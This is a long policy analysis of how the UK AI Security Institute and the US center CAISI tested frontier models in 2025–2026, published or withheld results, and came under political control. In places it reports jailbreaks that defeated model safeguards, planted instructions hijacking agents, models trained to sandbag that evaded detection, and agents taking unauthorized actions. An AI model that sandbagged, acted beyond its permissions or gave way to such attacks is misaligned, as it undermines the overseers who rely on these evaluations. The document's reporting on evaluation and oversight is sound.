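The institute's testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined. Some developers had made these jailbreaks much harder to find. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

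Like Kyle in Munich, the report discussed AI openly in general terms but revealed little about individual companies. It stated that safeguards fail everywhere without identifying whose safeguards had failed in ten minutes.

The institute was more direct about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. It evaluated the model that April and named it in the published results. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself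 once it had access to the network.

That is close to the kind of declaration that the conditional treaty would need. The institute named the model and described what it can do within days of Anthropic's announcement. But this did not test the institute's courage, because Anthropic had already announced the danger and was restricting access to the model because of it. No minister stood to lose much from the institute's confirmation.

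The persuasion research is a better test of whether staff could still work on an awkward subject, since Kyle had left it out of all his explanations of the new name. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all, and reported how far they agreed with a position before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study deals with politics and false information, subjects that the Trump administration tends to associate with censorship. The AI Security Institute published it in one of the world's leading journals ten months after the renaming and still features it on its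 home page.

In another study from late 2025, one team trained some models to deliberately underperform on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. The institute also funds outside alignment research through its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million and has Anthropic among its contributors. In August 2026 the institute published a report on AI agents that took unauthorized actions.

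Just Security notes that the UK institute did not publish a standalone assessment of a Chinese model until July 2026, when it published one on Kimi K3. Just Security also says the institute's published work covered only American systems until that year. This is true of its reports on single models but probably too strong for its work as a whole. The institute had measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks at six to ten months through most of 2025, and several of the leading open-weight models that year were Chinese.

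This also weakens the British record as evidence of independence. The models that the institute criticises by name come from American or Chinese companies. Google DeepMind, Britain's leading laboratory, is American-owned but based in London, and it has a research partnership with the institute. A damaging report about a DeepMind model would be stronger evidence of independence than several about Mythos Preview, but the publications above do not include one.

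### American reports on Chinese models

The US center published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, by Just Security's count. The first, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, and the next four covered Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results of the DeepSeek report, for which the center tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In simulated office work, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly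 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The center's tests in that report were real and the gaps they found were large, but the results were presented politically. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and credited Trump's Action Plan. The center also compared prices, which is useful to a buyer but has little to do with danger, and found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

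CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reads much more like ordinary science. The center judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. It made the comparison using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the center's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance on a task would succeed about 91% of the time if it were 400 points stronger.

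The center also checked the Chinese company Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, fairly close to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. Because models may have seen public questions during training, the center also used a private test in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

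Some findings were favourable to the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and when the center's software kept generating new attacks, it held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its refusals, so the center treated its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

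The shortest report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came from both institutes on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. The testers used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a scale of how far each exploit got. It never achieved "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

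| Subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | DeepSeek (2025) | GLM-5.2 (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Yes | Not among the main findings | Safeguards only | No |
| Safeguards against misuse | Claude only | Yes | Yes | Hacking only |
| Agent hijacking | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Party narratives and censorship | No | Yes | No | No |
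| Price or adoption | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Only through AI development skills | No | No | No |

The center covered hacking in all of these reports but did not test directly for loss of control in any of them. It also stopped reporting on propaganda, the one subject the Action Plan had specifically suggested it evaluate in Chinese models and publish results on. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked about the missing results and called them a "critical gap" (Khanna, 2026). Propaganda would be an odd subject to drop if the center were simply publishing whatever suited the White House.

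### American models in the margins

The center's reports do include information about American models, because it compares other models against them. In an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scores 57.2% on the browser exploit test, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. In their text on Kimi K3, published at about the same time, the institutes referred to the leading models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

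The same measurements could have supported a headline about American companies' models, which could use nearly half of a set of recent flaws in a widely used browser engine to take full control. UK AISI and CAISI presented this result as a measure of how far behind Kimi K3 was. They wrote that Kimi K3 was capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems because it had completed the network attack once. The strongest closed models had completed the same attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. The UK institute had already drawn that conclusion about Mythos Preview under its own name, but the US center had published no equivalent report on an American model.

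Some of the difference has a good technical reason. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, and nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the same ability may well be more dangerous in Kimi K3. That could justify a more worried tone, but it does not explain why the center published no reports on the American models.

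### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers had often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. By then the center had published five reports, the two joint reports of 2024 and the first three on Chinese models. If each report counts as one evaluation, the center had published at most one in eight.

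The true share is uncertain because the center did not say what it counts as an evaluation. Its DeepSeek report, for example, covered seven models and might count as seven evaluations. The pattern by country does not depend on how evaluations are counted.

| Period | Standalone reports on American models | Standalone reports on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, to the end of 2024 | 2 | 0 |
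| January 2025 to May 2026 | 0 | 3 |
| June to November 2026 | 0 | 2 |

The break came when the administration changed, about five months before Lutnick renamed the body. Some findings about American products still became public by another route. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hijacking attack could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This was a good result for users, possibly better than a critical report would have produced, but OpenAI chose when to disclose the flaws and did so after fixing them. Disclosure by the developer would be much less reliable for a flaw that the developer can't or doesn't want to fix.

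With no reports on American models, the center's silence about any one of them tells the public nothing.

### When did the reports stop?

News stories seem to give two dates for the end of the center's model assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, in a story that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people told the paper that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing while the government put a new executive order into effect. According to the story, Trump had signed the order "last week". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* dates the signing to 2 June, and Hsiao (2026) summarised the Journal's story on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports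 amid national security push*. The instruction therefore probably dates from the first ten days of June 2026, and Transformer also gives June.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. In a letter dated 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the block on publication.

But two reports appeared in between. CAISI (2026) dates its GLM-5.2 report 8 July and gives that as the day it completed the assessment, but the report includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the center must have released it on or after that date. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. Officials either allowed an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the instruction after a few weeks. Neither the center nor the White House has said which. No further model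 assessment seems to have come out by late November.

The halt was partial, and it stopped less than the headlines suggested, because the center had not published a report on an American model for 17 months when the instruction came. It probably affected mainly future reports, since the center had signed three new testing agreements only a month earlier.

The center has continued to publish guidance on testing, so AP's statement on 8 November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In February 2026 the center was asking for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, and NIST published a companion paper on statistics. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the paper mainly distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on all questions of that kind, which testers have to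 calculate separately. Testers who confuse the two can be far too confident about a small difference between models. The guidance on runaway agents that ExecutiveGov reported in October also came after the halt.

On 24 November the center issued a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. Good guidance would help outsiders run the trials with non-experts that Righetti wants, but it would not identify which models are dangerous.

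### Secrecy, classification and a small staff

A government laboratory might have several innocent reasons to test American models without publishing the results, such as protecting trade secrets. Companies lend the center unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and would not do so if they expected the weaknesses to be made public. This explains why the center would withhold results before a model's release. It is less convincing afterwards, because both institutes published results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 under the same kind of voluntary agreement, and the UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview. The center's renegotiated agreements may have stricter terms, but it has not published them. The companies do not appear to have asked for the halt. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was pressing officials to preserve the center's power.

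Classification explains some of the remaining gaps in what the center publishes. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and nobody should publish a list of the dangerous biology questions that a model answers well. But the center could report a score on a public hacking benchmark without revealing secrets, and it has done so for American models whenever it needed to compare them with a Chinese one. The administration has also kept its testing rules secret. MeriTalk reported that it met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework that summer but did not make the contents public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some of those documents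 may contain sensitive thresholds, but that is a weaker reason for withholding all of them.

The center's small staff could explain why it publishes little, but not why its reports cover only Chinese models. Fewer than about 45 people cannot write up 40 evaluations in as much detail as the 21-page GLM-5.2 report. But they finished that report 22 days after the model's release, and the shorter one on Kimi K3 after seven days. They had already run the American models through many of the same tests, so a short public note on one of them would have taken little extra work. Losing two directors between April and July must have made the center's work harder, but the instruction to stop came while it still had a director.

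The Wall Street Journal's sources suggested a more ordinary motive for the halt, a struggle over who controlled model testing. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over it, and that the June order gave a new group work the center was already doing. On this account, officials silenced the center to control the testing, whatever the tests might find. That is less sinister than suppressing a particular warning, and nobody has publicly identified a finding that the halt was meant to bury. But those officials would then also decide whether the next warning came out. When AP asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

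## American disputes over staff, models and reporting lines in 2026

The power struggle behind the publication halt lasted through most of 2026. Between April and October the center lost two directors, the Commerce Department deleted one of its announcements, and the government took a company's strongest models off the market with little help from its own testers. Much of what the public knows about these disputes comes from unnamed officials, often relayed by a second news outlet. The events are fairly well documented, but the motives are much less certain.

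### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the center's director on Monday 20 April and had left by Thursday. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, which relayed the same report, wrote that the White House pushed him out once it realised where he had worked.

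The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts could describe the same four days, since most people are still onboarding in their first week, but they differ on who made the decision. The department gave no reason for it.

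Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

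If the Post's sources are right, the objection to Burns was specifically about Anthropic. Concern about favoritism could be a legitimate reason for removing Burns, since the center tests Anthropic's models and a director who has just left the company might go easy on it. But Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, stayed on as the center's head of AI safety, so having worked at a company the center tests did not disqualify people in general.

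Burns had no time to make a finding, so he cannot have lost the job over an unwelcome one. His removal matters for two of the five conditions, a competent finding and the freedom to publish it. His successors know that the White House may dismiss a director over links to a company it dislikes. A director who concluded that an Anthropic model was safe might worry about seeming too friendly to the company, so the pressure could lead directors to exaggerate warnings as well as omit them.

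Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months in the post. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took over as acting director.

The timing gives that explanation some support. The Senate did not confirm Raman until 18 May, and Lutnick swore him in on 30 June, according to Financial Express, so the department might well have wanted a caretaker until then. But in April it had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" without mentioning a short stay, and NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed why Fall resigned. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

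Nobody has publicly connected Fall's departure to a test result. The center released its assessment of Kimi K3 three days after he resigned, so its technical work could continue without him. The vacancy would matter more if staff wanted to publish something the White House opposed. They would need a director to argue for them, and the acting director also runs the rest of NIST.

### The announcement that disappeared

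On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement was gone within days. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when Reuters checked the page on 11 May, it showed the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". The link later led to the center's site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions.

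Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, dates the deletion to Friday 8 May and cites the Washington Post's explanation, "sensitivity" at the White House. Politico had reported that Tuesday that the administration was considering government vetting of new models, but by Thursday it was backing away from tighter regulation. Meanwhile Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had proposed a separate testing center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The Post's sources described the conflict between the Commerce Department and national security aides as a "knife fight".

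The deleted text might have annoyed either side. It would have embarrassed officials who wanted to play down vetting, since it promised that the government would test models before release. It also described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that Cairncross's proposal would have put in doubt.

The agreements probably survived, since Reuters reported only that the announcement had been taken down, and Transformer's sources later said the center was still testing frontier models. So the center kept its access to models but lost some control over what it could publish. The announcement contained no warning about any model, and its main news was that three large companies had agreed to cooperate. If officials would take down a text that harmless, staff could expect them to scrutinize a damaging test result much more closely.

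### The June order and the NSA

Trump called off the signing of an executive order on testing hours before it was due on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed it privately on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, calls the result a "scaled-back version" of the May draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical, as does *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), which compares the order with a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The delay therefore seems to have changed little. BGR may have been thinking of earlier versions, which had asked companies for 90 days of access instead of 30.

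The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a process in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST.
2. The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order names the officials the director should consult, and none of them is from Commerce.
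3. Developers who choose to take part can give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The government then helps choose those partners.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

A ruling that a model is "covered" is the closest the United States comes to officially declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. It would still be a poor trigger for something like Barten's treaty. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help design a virus or deceive its operators would not be covered if it were bad at breaking into computers. The benchmark is classified, and the order does not require anyone to publish the result. The NSA is expert in hacking, but Uren points out that the AI companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are outside the NSA's specialty.

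The center does not appear in the order. It may have more influence in practice, as Transformer reported that it was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. Its formal position still fell, because Lutnick had made it the main contact for AI companies and it was now one of several bodies that the NSA and its partners might hear from.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also objected. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA's and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the center's reports on Chinese models in particular, and argued that open findings help American researchers and companies. Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to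 share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is less definite, as it clearly lets the director rule on the threshold but says only that agencies should share assessments "as appropriate".

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, the administration blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was the company's most powerful model, and Fable was a public version with filters to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Within days of Fable's release, Amazon and another security researcher claimed to have got past the filters, according to CyberScoop. Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, raised its concerns with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

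On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Lutnick's department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, published by the security firm Bright Defense, says that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and that the government disclosed neither its standard of evidence nor any way to appeal.

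Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

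Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that the researchers had used known flaws and code with flaws planted in it. She said they had extracted test scripts that an attacker could develop into something usable, but had not found new risks in real code. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

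The most important question is how much of Mythos's capability the jailbreak unlocked. In the center's own browser tests, an earlier Mythos model did much better than GPT-5.5, so a technique that unlocked all of Mythos would have been dangerous even if weaker models had similar vulnerabilities. The evidence outsiders have described suggests that the jailbreak unlocked much less. But officials may have known more than they disclosed, and they had to decide while the model was on sale.

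### Who decided

The center's researchers do not seem to have been the ones who judged the jailbreak. Transformer describes the center as "only peripherally involved" in the decision, and the result of a contest among people with the president's ear. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives Lutnick a larger role than Transformer does. Between them, the two accounts identify these people:

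| Person | Post | Reported part in June |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Heard Amazon's warning; later pressed Commerce to reopen access |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Signed the letter imposing the controls |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Joined Bessent in pressing for access |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Took part in the first discussions; thought the Treasury was too involved |
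| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Pushed for terms friendlier to industry |
| Chris Fall | Director of the center | Received a technical briefing; held talks with Anthropic after the ban |

Trump approved the ban soon after officials decided on it, according to the Washington Examiner. Fall's staff had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concludes that their results had little influence.

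The tests seem to have mattered more when the government lifted the ban. Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government on a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of the cases tested, according to Bright Defense. The center reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The government had already let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and it removed the remaining controls on 30 June, with customers regaining access to Fable the next day.

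Anthropic then said the center's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The prior safeguards were the ones in place when Lutnick banned the models. If Anthropic reported the center's view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the filters whose weakness had justified the ban. The center does not seem to have published its own account, and by then officials had told it to stop releasing model assessments, so the public had to rely on the company for the testers' opinion of its product. The condition that failed here was freedom to publish, even though the reported finding was reassuring.

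The remedy also fits poorly with the reason given in the letter, because a filter against one kind of prompt would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from using Fable in other ways. The government's main concern was probably the jailbreak, and export law was the tool it could use within hours.

### A government that did act

These controls are evidence against the simplest fear about unwelcome risks, that a government will ignore them to protect its AI industry. The administration took an American company's strongest models off the market over the company's objections, shortly after issuing an order that promised companies a voluntary system. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

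Kahn reported that some people in the industry saw the ban as another punishment for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

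OpenAI was not in the same kind of fight with the White House, but the government still asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and later approved a wider release, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This makes it less likely that the June controls were purely a vendetta. However, OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order that reached its own staff. Transformer says the center was peripheral to the GPT-5.6 decision too, so the center's tests do not explain the difference in treatment.

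In both cases the government responded to a possible danger, so the fifth condition held, at least for that month. The problem was in the earlier steps. Officials acted before their own testers had published any findings, on evidence that outsiders could not check, and the strongest known reason for the Fable ban came from another company. Deciding this way can lead officials to raise false alarms as easily as to miss real dangers. It also gives no assurance about the next case, because officials had no obligation to act quickly on Fable and could as easily ignore a better-supported warning about a company they prefer. The Brennan Center, which studies law and democracy, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

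### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was a named participant but the center was not. Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order required the Treasury to set up within 30 days, and that part of the order did not mention Commerce.

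The work of its cyber team made the center an obvious candidate for Gold Eagle. But the programme exists to get flaws reported and fixed, and an agency can test models well without taking part in that. The center's absence is weaker evidence that officials had sidelined it than its small part in the Fable decision is. Still, the center had no named place in a programme where its findings could have led directly to repairs.

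### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information relayed in the Reuters story carried by CNA. The report did not name the officials. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around April.

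If that is right, Cairncross was already one of the center's managers, with Lutnick's consent, when he and other officials reportedly halted its publications in June. The halt would then look more like a decision by people the Commerce Department had let in than interference by outsiders. Commerce would also seem less able to protect the center from the White House than the "knife fight" stories suggest.

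A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. The events of June support this argument. Fall's team had tested Fable but had little influence on the ban, and testers who work beside the decision-makers might at least be heard before the next one. Cairncross's office may not be the right place for them, though. Lawfare doubted that the office had been driving the government's response to Mythos.

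On 8 November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in a story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in another form. Critics feared that the center's findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan experts could shape policy on such powerful technology. Others told the AP that being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

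Both sides could be right, because the move could make someone powerful more likely to respond to a finding and the public less likely to learn of it. An informal reporting line is worse for outsiders than a formal transfer, because it leaves no document showing who is responsible or who may change a report.

In October Trump also put an intelligence official in charge of the wider effort, naming Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work to maintain American leadership in AI. In May, Cairncross had wanted to put a testing center in the office Clayton now runs. The appointment did not move the center there, but it made an official whose field keeps most of its findings secret the coordinator of AI policy. Clayton also heads the new Super Intelligence Force. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally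 established the force and had commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts.

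## British access to models and the November 2026 warning

In September 2026, Sean Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. The British government announced in October that testing of the latest models was under way. On 29 November, the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control.

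### Mythos 5.1 stays in America

The Financial Times reported in early September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* repeated the story on 9 September, the day Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey raised it in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to protect it. The Cabinet Office answered more directly, saying the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before, ahead of its public release.

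Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The missing model was Mythos 5.1, the successor to one of the two models that Lutnick's department had blocked in June. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. De Zoete argued that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair point about abilities, since rival companies tend to reach similar levels within months of one another, but a weaker one about safeguards and hidden behavior, which depend on how a company trained a particular model.

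On 24 September Politico reported a reason for the gap. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The request to withhold the models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's account as relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico's other source was a person familiar with the matter, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. But an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

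The American official also said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's evaluations of Mythos Preview in April and of Astra only weeks before the report. Perhaps the Americans had already finished reviewing Astra, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied. It may have come from Trump's June order, because that order puts the US government ahead of other trusted partners. If so, Britain had become one of the partners that had to wait for access.

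### How a foreign government can silence a tester

The UK institute gets its models from American companies under agreements that either side can leave, so the White House only had to ask the companies, not Britain. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, explains that the companies could have refused but would have risked angering the White House. The June export controls had also shown how quickly the administration could turn a request into an order. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible.

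The British institute's mandate, budget, staff and freedom to publish were the same after the request as before it, but it had no findings about Mythos 5.1 because it did not have the model to test.

In the invented example of 2,000 models, suppose nobody suppresses any warnings, but the institute gets only half of the models, chosen at random. It misses 20 of the 100 dangerous models it tests and never sees the other 100. That leaves 120 dangerous models among the 1,875 with no warning, or 6.4%, the same share as when an institute tests every model and half its warnings are suppressed. The share is higher if the withheld half contains more of the dangerous models, which is likely when a government holds back the strongest models first. If that half contained 150 of the 200 dangerous models, the share would be about 8.4%.

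Readers can undo much of this damage if they know which models the institute has tested. The chance of danger is 2.3% for a model it tested without giving a warning, but still 10% for one it never received. De Zoete's admission about Mythos 5.1 therefore helped the public by showing that the institute's silence about that model was not reassuring.

The American reason for the request was serious. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could be used against American systems, so it makes sense to repair the flaws before more people can use it. But this reason concerns hacking, and the testers lost access to Mythos 5.1 for every purpose, including testing whether it would deceive its operators.

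A temporary delay in access can also do lasting harm, because testers are most useful to a developer before release, when it can fix flaws more easily. A tester that has lost access to one model may be more careful about what it publishes on the next, though nobody has reported that the British institute softened its findings for this reason.

A British law would only partly solve the problem. In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that the government would make the voluntary agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Parliament could then have required companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so it would have lost nothing there by withholding the model.

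### The October announcement

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, described this as the reversal of a US policy that had required White House approval first. But Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, which fits the government's earlier position, as ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

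The announcement did not make clear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or the newest OpenAI models. Narayan did not list all the models under test, and his one example was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the White House had asked to hold back. Narayan's general assurance that Britain would be able to test the latest generation suggests that the institute had received their models or soon would.

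When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome would be, though he was "very confident" about the latest models, according to NDTV Profit. He credited a recent summit involving King Charles III with helping ministers and technology executives to talk, and The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself. Access won this way depends on the goodwill of the people the government lobbied.

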